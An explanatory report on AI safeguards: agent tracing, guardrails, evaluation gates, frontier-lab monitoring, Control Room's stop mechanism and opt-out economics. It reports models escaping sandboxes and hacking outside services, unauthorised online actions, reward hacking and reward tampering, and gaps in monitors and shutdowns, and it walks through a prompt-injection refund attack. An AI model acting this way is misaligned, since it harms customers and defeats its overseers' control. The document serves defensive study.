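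Suppose the agent refunds $400 to the wrong customer. An ordinary log might show only that a refund was made. To find the cause, an investigator needs the text the model received, including any letter or search result. Without the letter, the investigator can't tell whether the model misread a claim number or followed an instruction hidden in it. The trace should also include the tool call with its exact parameters. It should identify the versions of the model, prompt and guardrail, because any of them may have changed since. Finally, it should record which check allowed the refund and whether the agent used its own login or an employee's.

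A team's development kit, the library it uses to build the agent, determines whether it gets such a trace by default. OpenAI's Agents SDK automatically traces model calls, tool calls, guardrail checks and hand-offs between agents, and sends the traces to OpenAI. LangChain, another popular kit, sends traces to its companion service LangSmith only after a developer turns tracing on. Customers also have to enable logging before Bedrock saves the text of prompts and answers, or before they can view that text in Model Armor.

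A platform group can make up for this. Some of Microsoft's ready-made policies install a logging setting wherever it is missing. The group can also record traffic at the model gateway, which handles each model call. But unless tool calls pass through the gateway too, those records won't show whether the refund was paid.

### Logs that nobody may read

A complete trace of an AI insurance agent contains medical details, addresses and bank information. These details make the trace useful to investigators but also attractive to thieves, so many companies sign zero-retention contracts, under which the model's provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers. Customers with these contracts can't use OpenAI's default tracing, so the companies with the most sensitive data have to build their own logs.

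The contract doesn't stop the insurer from keeping a trace on its own systems, but privacy law and the company's promises may limit who can read it and for how long. Faulkner and colleagues point out that, as a result, operators can see what a guardrail decided but can't check whether it was right.

They propose having another model estimate whether each guardrail decision was correct, so that no person has to read the text. They gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples and tested it on datasets that none of the examples came from. Always trusting Granite Guardian would be right 58% of the time, while GPT-5.4 correctly judged 84% of its decisions. For the other two guardrails, accuracy rose from 68% to 79% and from 69% to 83%. Some of this gain may come only from GPT-5.4 being a much better judge of harmful text than the guardrails. If so, a company that could afford GPT-5.4 might prefer to use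 it as the guardrail.

The method nearly stopped working when the text was also hidden from the machine by replacing each message with a "fingerprint", a string of bits with added noise meant to prevent anyone from reconstructing the words. Accuracy then changed by between −0.5 and +3.1 percentage points. On this evidence, a company can't yet have both strong privacy from machines and a reliable check on its guardrails.

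A workable compromise is for the insurer to keep a log of events (which tool ran, how much it paid and which rule allowed it) for a long time, but delete the conversations after a few weeks. Anyone investigating after that would know what the agent did, but might not be able to find out why.

The EU's AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months in most cases. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

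The listed uses include assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An agent that answers questions about existing claims would probably fall outside the list. The insurer's platform group may still find it easier to keep six months of logs for every system than to work out which systems the law covers, but it would then hold a lot of personal data that no law requires it to keep.

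### The parts of an evaluation harness

Developers can use logs to see what went wrong with real customers, and evaluations to look for problems before any customer is involved. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released an open-source evaluation harness called Inspect. It is a good example of how the parts of an evaluation fit together.

An Inspect evaluation is called a task. It contains a set of test cases, each with an input and usually a target, which might be the right answer or a description of a good one. A solver produces the model's response. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the answer, while a more elaborate one lets the model use tools over many steps. A scorer then compares the result with the target, by exact matching, by running a program or by asking another model to grade it. For the insurer's refund rules,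 a task might look like this:

```
Task(
    dataset = json_dataset("refund_cases.jsonl"),
    solver  = [use_tools(find_claim(), issue_refund()), generate()],
    scorer  = model_graded_qa(),
    sandbox = "docker"
)
```

The last line specifies a sandbox, here a container managed by the program Docker. This matters if the model writes and runs code, because Inspect otherwise runs tools in the same process as the evaluation. Even with a sandbox specified, a tool runs there only if its author wrote it to, so `issue_refund` in this example should be a harmless imitation of the real tool.

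Inspect provides some safeguards by default. It logs every run, recording the full conversation, tool calls, scores and settings for each case, and includes a log viewer. If a team requests a Docker sandbox without supplying its own network configuration, Inspect starts the container with no internet connection. This makes the insurer's network rule from the start of the report a default in a public tool. But if a team writes its own configuration and omits the line that disables networking, the container gets Docker's usual settings, which include a network connection.

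The team still has to choose what to test. Inspect has a companion library of ready-made evaluations, but they mostly test general abilities and dangerous knowledge, and none covers this insurer's refund rules.

Several prominent testers have adopted Inspect. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, switched to it from its own harness. Epoch AI, a research group, uses it to run benchmarks, and Google DeepMind has published some of its dangerous-capability tests in Inspect's format. A shared format makes it easier for one group to rerun another's tests. There is no reliable count of how many ordinary companies use Inspect, and its use by specialist testers does not show what a busy software team at an insurer, for example, would do.

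### An evaluation as a release gate

A harness becomes an automatic safeguard when the build pipeline runs it and acts on the result. Whenever somebody changes the agent's model, prompt, tools or guardrail, the pipeline runs the evaluation, reads the score from the log, and blocks the release if the score is below a threshold. Cloud providers have begun selling parts of this system. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) introduced an evaluation service for agents. Microsoft's platform can run evaluations before release and on live traffic, and raise alerts when results cross a threshold. An alert only reports the problem, so a company that wants to block releases automatically still has to connect the results to its pipeline.

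The threshold is easy to set badly. Suppose the gate has 200 test cases and requires 95% of them to pass. An agent whose true pass rate is exactly 95% would fail the gate by chance about four times in ten. Engineers would soon learn to rerun the gate until the agent passed. The platform group could use more cases, or set the threshold a little below the current version's usual score so that only a clear decline blocks a release.

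Rare disasters need a separate gate because they barely change an average score. If the agent reveals another customer's data in one of 200 test cases, it scores 99.5% but should not be released. Even if it leaks nothing in 200 cases, the true leak rate could be as high as about 1.5%, using the standard 95% confidence limit. At 100,000 conversations a month, that would allow up to about 1,500 leaks. A 200-case test can catch an agent that leaks often, but to prevent rarer leaks, the insurer needs an exact rule on which records the agent may open.

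A gate in the pipeline also misses changes made outside the pipeline. A provider may update a model or filter without changing its name, so the agent can behave differently even though the insurer has released nothing. Running the same evaluation every night would catch some of these changes.

### The same model, different scores

A model's benchmark score depends partly on the harness, the program that runs the test. In 2023, Hugging Face compared three harnesses for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after users noticed that its public leaderboard disagreed with published results. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored about 64% with two of the harnesses and 49% with the third. Falcon 40B scored 56% to 57% with the first two and 53% with the third, so which model scored higher depended on the harness.

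The programs used the same questions but scored the answers in three different ways, all of them reasonable. One compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. Another checked which letter the model would write. The program with the odd results used the probability of the whole answer, letter and text together.

These models are now very old, but agents have made the problem larger, because their results depend more on the solver. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. In late 2025 its maintainers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with their own agent program and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When they corrected grading mistakes by hand, the score rose to 95%. Anyone who had relied on the 42% to decide that the model was too weak to be dangerous would have badly underestimated its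 ability.

Filters between a test and the model can also distort the results. *RAIL Guard* (2026) scored several models' answers in six fields but has no customer-service score for GPT-5.2, because a content filter at the API left too few valid answers.

The insurer should therefore test the whole agent, with the same prompt, tools and guardrail it will use with customers. It should also keep the harness version fixed. Before the platform group upgrades the shared harness, it needs to run the old and new versions on the same unchanged agent. Otherwise, every team's score may change on the same day, and nobody will know whether the agents got worse.

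### A new agent that inherits all three

Now suppose the team of six builds its customer-service agent in an AWS account where the platform group has already set up the safeguards. The team writes a prompt and connects two tools, without making any decisions about safety. An organisation-wide guardrail checks every model call, and all tools go through a gateway that allows refunds only below $500. The gateway and the agent send traces to a central log, and the pipeline blocks any version that fails the refund tests.

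A customer who pastes in abusive text gets a refusal, and one who demands $5,000 gets no money even if the model's reply promises it. If a new prompt causes the agent to stop asking for a claim number, the evaluation gate will probably catch the error before release. These safeguards are valuable to a small team, which needs perhaps a few days to adapt to the platform.

The most common harm will probably be a polite but wrong answer. If the agent tells a customer that a policy covers flood damage when it doesn't, content filters would let the answer through because it contains nothing hateful, violent or confidential. In *RAIL Guard*, 0.5% to 5.5% of customer-service answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.3 fell below the safety threshold that the researchers had chosen for their own scoring system. Newer models have since overtaken all three, and the test questions may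 have been harder than real ones. At those rates, 100,000 conversations would contain 500 to 5,500 poor answers.

Attackers can also split a harmful request into several messages that each look innocent. A check that examines only the latest message, like the one in AWS's sample code, would miss the harmful request. To catch such attacks, *DeepContext* (2026) proposes a detector that tracks the conversation's direction.

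A hidden instruction in an attached letter is more dangerous, because it can make the agent misuse a permission it has. Suppose the instruction is to refund $499 to a new bank account. The guardrail may well miss the injection, and the gateway will allow the payment because the tool, the user and the amount all satisfy the rule. The trace will record everything accurately, but if nobody has attached a monitor for refunds to new accounts, the insurer may learn of the payment only when the real customer reports it.

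The letter could also ask for ten refunds of $499. The example rule checks each payment separately, so all $4,990 would go out. A limit of one refund per customer per month would stop this, but the six people who handle the refunds would have to ask for it. They know that this insurer's customers hardly ever need two, which a platform group serving fifty teams can't know.

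## How do frontier laboratories build safeguards into their research infrastructure?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic moved safeguards out of individual projects and into their shared research infrastructure, which is the closest thing to a direct test of safe defaults in AI development. Their researchers run unfinished models, some of which are skilled at hacking, on shared computing clusters. This makes containment harder for them than for the insurer's platform group, whose agent answers questions and pays small refunds.

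Both companies had concentrated their protections on the work they thought most dangerous, and both then had serious incidents during evaluations. Their new rules mostly extend protection to work that had less of it. It is hard to tell whether the rules have reduced harm, because nearly all the evidence comes from the companies' own posts.

### Why research needs its own safeguards

Inference means running a model to get output from it. Laboratories do this when they evaluate a model and when their own staff use it as a coding agent. They also do it in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by giving it tasks and rewarding success. A model with tools can affect real systems in any of these settings.

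Safeguards designed for customers are not enough during research. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Evaluators also remove some safeguards on purpose, because a hacking test reveals little about a model that refuses to hack. The research platform therefore has to limit what a model can access and monitor what it does, without relying on the model to behave well.

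### OpenAI extends its monitoring

Before August 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs. It considered these activities the riskiest because they can combine strong models with tools and sensitive systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the monitors did not cover all training and inference with tools.

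In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models were taking an evaluation, a kind of work OpenAI had not prioritised. OpenAI's August post doesn't mention whether monitors covered that test.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. On 7 August the company determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its risk framework. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, for any purpose.

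A capability threshold like this saves money on weaker models, but OpenAI has to rely partly on forecasts to decide whether a new model meets it. The tests that measure the model's abilities are themselves risky jobs, so the monitors need to be on before the results come in.

OpenAI describes a monitor that works in stages:

1. A classifier inspects the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step.
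2. If the classifier finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use increasing amounts of computing power. They examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system picks up concerning activity.
4. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

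The last step also has a default, which is to stop the job when the teams are unsure. If the default were to continue, a tired engineer who received an ambiguous alert could leave the job running by doing nothing.

Checking in stages makes it practical to screen every token, but the later investigators receive only what the first classifier passes on. If the classifier catches 90% of dangerous episodes and the investigators recognise 90% of those, the system catches 81% overall (0.9 × 0.9). These rates are hypothetical because OpenAI's post doesn't include any.

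The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing that the monitors cover, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. The increase in the company's total computing is less than 20%, because the monitors don't cover all of it. For example, if 60 of every 100 units of inference are monitored, monitoring adds 12 units.

### Old jobs have to requalify

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The pause covered workloads that were already running, whereas cloud providers usually apply a new rule only to new resources. OpenAI soon restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

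The new standards require stronger sandboxes for jobs that run code written by a model. OpenAI designed its network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service is not enough to open a route to the internet. Jobs that involve Astra, specialist cyber models or other cyber work must meet the strictest standard. In mid-August, a significant number of these workloads had yet to move to the new environments, and safety and alignment work was due to move first.

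Requiring every job to meet the standard avoids the many old, exempt resources that caused problems for Google's web code and Amazon's storage buckets. A laboratory can do this because it owns the jobs, whereas Amazon would have broken its customers' websites by doing the same. The requirement also gives researchers a strong reason to migrate, since a job that doesn't meet the standard doesn't run. But OpenAI reports great cost and delays to frontier research, including a two-week pause in RL training on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold when it published the post.

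In October, OpenAI tightened the network rule again by moving frontier training and evaluation into offline environments. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. The insurer's closed connection was a default that a team could change, whereas OpenAI now enforces the restriction for its most capable models.

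### Control Room and the 35-second stop

An alert does little good if nobody can stop the job. In September an OpenAI research model got past its network restrictions, and a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes. Someone acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually (timings from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)). The alert had come well within OpenAI's 30-minute target.

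In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. The timing suggests that the failed shutdown influenced the system, but OpenAI's *Control Room* attributes it more generally to the growing risk from more powerful models.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how a stop works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. A job needs the model for every new step, and each time it asks for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. In simplified form:

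```
when a job asks a model for output:
   if Control Room is down or someone has tampered with it:  refuse
   if Control Room has marked the job as stopped:            refuse
   otherwise:                                                run the model
```

Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores, or caches, recent responses from Control Room instead of checking with it every time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

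Under the August targets, an alert could take 30 minutes and the teams could spend another 30 deciding what to do, so the 35 seconds would be less than 1% of the total delay. For the most dangerous cases, it matters more that the monitors can also pause a job without waiting for a person. Refusing output doesn't by itself end a program that the agent has already started, so the sandbox still has to contain whatever is running.

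When Control Room fails, the affected jobs get no output until it recovers. Engineers call this failing closed. It prevents an accident or a hostile agent from freeing a job by disabling the control system. But an ordinary fault in Control Room could halt frontier research across the company, and researchers with deadlines will then want a way around it.

OpenAI says Control Room connects every research inference workload, including training, evaluation and data processing. 凤凰网, however, reports that it covers all research jobs on frontier models and is still being extended to others. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model offline.

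Control Room also helps find jobs that bypass it, which is one of the hardest problems for an internal platform. If the software that runs the models serves only jobs registered with Control Room, an unregistered job gets no output. The remaining gap would be a copy of a model running on machines outside the system.

### A safety case before a training run

Monitors and stop buttons act after a job has started. OpenAI also wants its researchers to show beforehand that a run is safe enough. For this it has borrowed the safety case, which safety-critical industries have used in the past. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting.

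In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

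A safety case is harder to write for training than for deployment because the model doesn't exist yet. An argument that was sound on the first day may be wrong by the tenth if the model has learned something nobody expected. OpenAI's proposal to require documentation before a run continues, as well as before it starts, is therefore sensible.

Control Room would be a natural place to enforce the requirement. It already controls whether a job may use a model, so OpenAI could make an approved safety case a condition of that permission. A job without an approved case would get no output, much as an unsafe database query doesn't compile at Google. But software can only check that somebody approved the case, not whether the argument is sound, and the people who judge the argument would normally work for the company that wants the run to go ahead.

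### Anthropic freezes its training environments

Anthropic had a problem with the tasks it used for training. A reinforcement learning (RL) environment contains a task, the tools for doing it and a grader that awards the reward. If the grader is faulty, a model may earn the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and training then reinforces it.

A model can carry a habit learned in one training environment into others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, apparently because other environments mentioned a reviewer.

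Anthropic had an automated system that reviewed every environment before and during training. But by spring 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and a person had to resolve every issue it flagged. The company also discovered that several misconfigurations in its shared training software had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is really doing.

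In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the shared software while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. Anthropic now requires environments and their rewards to follow a common specification, which includes technical protection against accidental training on reasoning. It also rebuilt its review process, and reviewers had to recertify every repaired environment before it could enter another run.

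During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. The faults ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks, so not all of them were safety problems. There is no matching figure for later months, so we can't tell whether the new specification keeps faulty environments out.

The specification probably works better for faults that an exact rule can prevent. Software can enforce "Never train on the model's reasoning", just as it enforces the invariants in Google's libraries. Anthropic still depends on monitors and reviewers to find bad graders, because "No model can fool this grader" is not exact enough for software to enforce. It admits that the monitors have missed some flawed environments and that reviewers have wrongly dismissed some flags.

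### Anthropic's network default and its edges

Anthropic's security team began a second project in April because it believed the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Well-resourced attackers might try to steal Mythos, and staff were using many more autonomous agents. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

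One result is that Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. This is the insurer's network rule applied at the scale of a laboratory. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs are exempt, so outsiders can't tell what share of jobs the rule covers.

The default could not have prevented the incidents Anthropic reported in July, because it applied only to Anthropic's own clusters. The incidents happened in an outside company's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's own evaluations also had less protection than its other work, and it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic concedes that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

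In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Blocking internet access by default wouldn't have prevented this either, because the testers wanted the connection open. Some of the riskiest jobs on the platform may have a good reason for an exemption.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors its evaluations in real time. If a model tries to escape, probes its surroundings aggressively or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action immediately is a stronger safeguard than sending an alert half an hour later, but every false alarm ends a legitimate test. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in higher-risk RL environments, modified so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade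 it. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

Anthropic has less control over outside testers. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should run evaluations in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, verify this before each evaluation, monitor each run, and end it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. These commitments are closer to written advice than to an enforced policy, but Anthropic supplies the connection to the model, so it could enforce part of the standard there.

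Staff could also bypass the new protections by accident, for example by starting an agent in an unusual way that leaves out the monitor or sandbox the normal route includes. At the end of August, Anthropic was still building controls on internal inference to prevent this. If these controls work, protection will depend on the model an employee uses rather than the tool they start it with.

### What laboratories disclosed in 2025

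A 2025 survey gives a rough baseline for these changes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked companies about safeguards for broad internal use of frontier models. It published answers from OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta.

OpenAI said that a model would need extra safeguards during development once it reached, or was forecast to reach, "Critical" capability, and that it had no such model yet. It also reported that staff had broad access to a model before outside safety tests of it had finished. One of the other four companies required the same effort to manage risk for internal use as for release, and another had no formal requirements for internal use.

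Two of the five companies restricted staff access to "helpful-only" models, which are trained to comply with requests without the usual refusals. One of them also kept all inputs and outputs from internal use for at least 30 days. A third company replied that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. None of the five reported analysing all internal interactions or monitoring suspicious outputs live. OpenAI and Anthropic now report doing something close to both for much of their riskiest work. If these reports are accurate, the two companies have made substantial progress in about a year.

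These answers aren't enough to rank the laboratories. Readers can't tell from a ticked box how well a safeguard works, and a company with a complicated system may have found no box that fitted. OpenAI and Anthropic also published their detailed accounts partly because they had incidents to explain. A laboratory that has said less may have weaker safeguards, or it may have had fewer incidents.

Formal policies can also leave gaps around internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that the company releases, but internal use only in some cases. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's research platform comes from posts the company chose to publish, and it could stop publishing them.

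### What prompted the changes

| Date in 2026 | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic freezes and rebuilds its RL environments | Faults outpaced reviewers; some runs trained on reasoning by accident |
| April | Anthropic's security project, including the block on outbound traffic | A forecast that stronger models and more agents would raise the risk |
| July | OpenAI pauses staff access to a long-running model, then restores it with more monitoring | New kinds of failure during internal use |
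| August | OpenAI expands monitoring and isolation | The Hugging Face incident and evidence about Astra's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic reports real-time blocking in evaluations and new practices for partners | Incidents in outside test environments |
| October | OpenAI takes frontier training offline | A series of incidents, including the one in September |
| November | OpenAI announces Control Room | Growing general risk, by OpenAI's account; a failed shutdown in September |

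Most of these changes followed a failure, and the July episode was fairly typical. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring access.

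Safeguards added in response to failures tend to protect the last place that failed. Anthropic's security project was the clearest exception, since the company acted on a forecast. But that forecast concerned attackers and Anthropic's own clusters, and the July incidents came from someone else's test environment.

OpenAI's 2025 promise that a model with "Critical" capability would need extra safeguards during development also had some effect. When Astra seemed to be approaching that level, the company extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Because the rule was already written, OpenAI had a set point at which to act. It might have acted more slowly without the Hugging Face incident a few weeks earlier, but there is no way to know.

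OpenAI and Anthropic were more alike than public statements at the time suggested. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and that some were still awaiting review.

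### Is there any evidence that the safeguards work?

A few pieces of evidence are useful, but none measures how much harm the new defaults have prevented. OpenAI's September incident tested the monitor and the shutdown on a real case, and only the monitor worked quickly. Control Room is a reasonable response to that failure, and OpenAI can test its 35-second limit in drills. Drills wouldn't show how often the monitors miss an incident, because a missed incident never produces an order to stop.

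Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for escapes. In evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach unauthorized outside resources. It did find that models had exploited misconfigured sandboxes, but without compromising outside systems. The result is mildly encouraging for shared tools, but it applies only to evaluations that used the shared sandbox, and the automated monitors Anthropic used for the search may have missed something.

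An experiment at Anthropic provides better evidence that cleaning up training environments matters. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had reward-hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked simulated companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

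The comparison with the earlier version of the same model makes it likely that the bad environments caused the change. It doesn't show how much the April clean-up helped, because the experiment used 80 environments chosen for their faults, while the flagged ones had made up only a little over a tenth of the normal mix. A closer test would train one copy of a model on the mix from before the freeze and another on the repaired mix, then run both through the same simulations. That would be expensive, but Anthropic has all the materials.

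## Should teams be able to switch a safeguard off, and what does it cost them?

OpenAI delayed its own research until old jobs met a new standard. Few companies would accept such delays for every safeguard, so they have to decide who may switch one off, and on what terms. A sensible rule lets a team decide alone when it would bear the harm itself, such as losing its own test results, but requires someone outside the team to agree when the harm would fall on customers or other teams.

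Surveys suggest that compulsory platforms slow work down somewhat, but the surveys can't show how much of the slowdown comes from the safeguards and how much from everything else a platform does.

### The case for letting teams leave

Default safeguards suit ordinary jobs but can get in the way of valuable, unusual ones. A researcher who studies prompt injection, for example, has to feed a model the poisoned documents that a guardrail blocks. If the platform allows no exceptions, the company will learn less about the attacks it most needs to understand.

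Teams also know things that a platform group can't. In Heavybit's *Developer Empathy with Jason Chan of Netflix*, Chan, who led security there, says he wants to make as few decisions as possible and give other teams the context to make their own. For example, only the insurer's refunds team knew it would be safe to set a monthly refund limit.

Sometimes the platform group is wrong. One commercial filter described earlier flagged 28% of harmless questions about a European law. A legal team using that filter needs a way to switch it off until it is fixed, and the team's request to do so may be how the platform group learns of the problem.

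### Why the riskiest teams leave first

A team that switches off a safeguard gets all of the time saved, while other people bear most of the added risk. Suppose a safeguard costs a team b days of work a year and prevents expected harm worth h days, of which the team itself would bear a share s. If the team considers only its own interests, it keeps the safeguard when

b < s × h.

The company is better off keeping it whenever b < h.

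Suppose two teams would each bear a tenth of any harm. The first, a reporting team, loses one day a year to the network block, which prevents 20 days' worth of harm. Its share of that harm would be two days, so it keeps the block. The second, a research team that runs agents on live data, loses 15 days a year to the block, which prevents 100 days' worth of harm. Its share would be only ten days, so it switches the block off, and the company is 85 days worse off.

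The numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably common. Internet access, powerful tools and live data make a team's work riskier and also make a network block more of a nuisance.

Engineers care about harm to other people, and a manager who expects to lose their job over a leak bears more than a tenth of the cost. Netflix pairs freedom with "responsibility" partly for this reason. But serious incidents are rare, so a team can leave a safeguard off for years and notice only the time saved.

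### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence on the drawbacks of platforms comes from DORA (2024), a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build software. It compared people who use an internal developer platform, the shared tools their company provides, with people who don't.

| Outcome | People with a platform, compared with people without |
|---|---|
| Individual productivity | 8% higher |
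| Team performance | 10% higher |
| Organisational performance | 6% higher |
| Throughput (how quickly changes reach users) | 8% lower |
| Stability (how rarely changes fail or need rework) | 14% lower |

People using a platform reported getting more done, but their software changes moved more slowly and failed more often. DORA had not expected this and could only guess at the reasons. Each change may have to wait for every automated step, such as a test or a security check. Teams may release riskier changes because they know they can reverse them quickly. The platform may also run whatever tests a team supplies, even if the team has stopped improving them. Or companies may have built platforms because their software was already unstable.

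Two other results are more relevant to whether teams should have a choice. People who had to use the platform for everything reported 6% lower throughput, and productivity was 5% higher where people could finish their tasks without help from another team. Waiting for other people may therefore be more of a problem than the rules themselves, in which case an automatic check that takes a minute would slow teams down far less than a form that takes a week.

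Productivity also seems to dip temporarily as a platform ages. It rose at first, then fell and later recovered, so a company that measures only once may do so during the dip.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) compared good platforms with poor ones, because 90% of organisations had a platform by then. It scored each platform by how many of 12 desirable features people said it had. Better platforms were associated with better performance and modestly higher throughput, but also with slightly more instability. The two surveys' throughput findings are compatible, since a good platform can be faster than a bad one even if both are slower than having none.

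DORA calls the extra instability a manageable trade-off because a good platform makes failures easy to reverse. That reasoning is reasonable for a broken web page, but a company shouldn't apply it to the safeguards that prevent leaks of medical records, because it can't reverse a leak.

The 2025 survey also found that heavy users of AI tools reported more friction when their company had a good platform. The suggested explanation is that such platforms stop people from using AI inappropriately. If so, some of the friction comes from safeguards working as intended, but the survey can't show how much of it prevented harm.

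### How far to trust these numbers

The figures are self-reported. The productivity result, for example, is a difference on a ten-point scale built from survey answers, so 8% doesn't mean 8% more software. RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025) doubts that employees would admit to being ineffective, or that a developer can judge how well a whole product is doing. The survey is anonymous, according to a talk published by GOTO, which should make employees more willing to admit to being ineffective but wouldn't help developers judge a whole product.

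The comparison group in 2024 was also small and probably unusual. 89% of respondents used a platform, so the results depend on comparing them with the other 11%, who may work at smaller companies or on simpler products. In 2025 DORA began calling its results comparisons instead of effects, which is more accurate.

The definitions also changed in 2024, when, according to RedMonk, the time teams take to recover from a failure moved from the stability measure to the throughput measure. Some of that year's 8% fall in throughput could therefore reflect slower recovery, which would be some evidence against the idea that platforms make failures quick to fix.

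Google sells cloud platforms, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But it published an unflattering result in 2024, which makes deliberate bias less likely.

Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, reports that DORA is skipping its 2026 survey and moving towards interviews and observation. Circei, whose company sells software measurement tools, warns that vendors like it will now fill the gap. The closest substitute is a November survey by CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, and the research firm SlashData. Of the developers who managed their own tools, 54% used "hybrid approaches" for AI work, compared with 5% at organisations that built their own platforms. Practice therefore seems more uniform at companies that build platforms, although those companies may have wanted uniformity in the first place.

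### Competing on convenience

Some companies let teams choose and try to make the safe option the easiest one. Netflix calls this a paved road, and Spotify calls it a golden path. Netflix's security group under Chan helped to popularise the term "paved road" in *Security for High Velocity Engineering*. InfoQ's *The "Paved Road" PaaS for Microservices at Netflix* (2017) describes a platform of standard, compatible components that come with sensible settings, which teams can customise.

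A team may leave the road, but it then has to do for itself what the platform would have done. Xebia's *Is the Paved Road Right for You* points out that this includes making sure its work complies with the company's rules. If leaving would cost the team c days of extra work a year, it stays when

b < s × h + c.

The research team above loses 15 days to the block and would bear ten days' worth of harm without it, so the team will keep the block if the platform saves it six days a year. The insurer might provide those savings with a fast internal copy of common packages and ready access to powerful machines. This works only if the team has to leave the platform to switch off the safeguard. If it can turn off the block and keep the machines, c is zero and the team will turn the block off.

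Engineers don't adopt every paved road. Patrick Thomas, a Netflix security engineer, acknowledged in the talk *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale* (Thomas, 2022) that some end up as dead ends or "vaguely-gravel-like paths". Thomas advised treating security tools as products, with product managers who find out what engineers need.

Old projects are harder to bring onto shared infrastructure, because moving them takes work and brings their owners little benefit. Moderne's *Freedom and responsibility is great for platform engineering* describes a campaign to persuade product teams to make changes that other teams needed. The campaign included automatically generated videos titled "Here's Who You Hurt Today", which showed photographs of engineers on the affected teams, set to a sad song. Hardly anybody made the changes. Product engineers kept replying that they would accept the change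 if someone else made it, so the platform side built OpenRewrite, a tool that makes the same edit across many projects. Moderne sells software for this, but the story is believable, and it suggests that a platform group should send teams a finished change to approve instead of a request.

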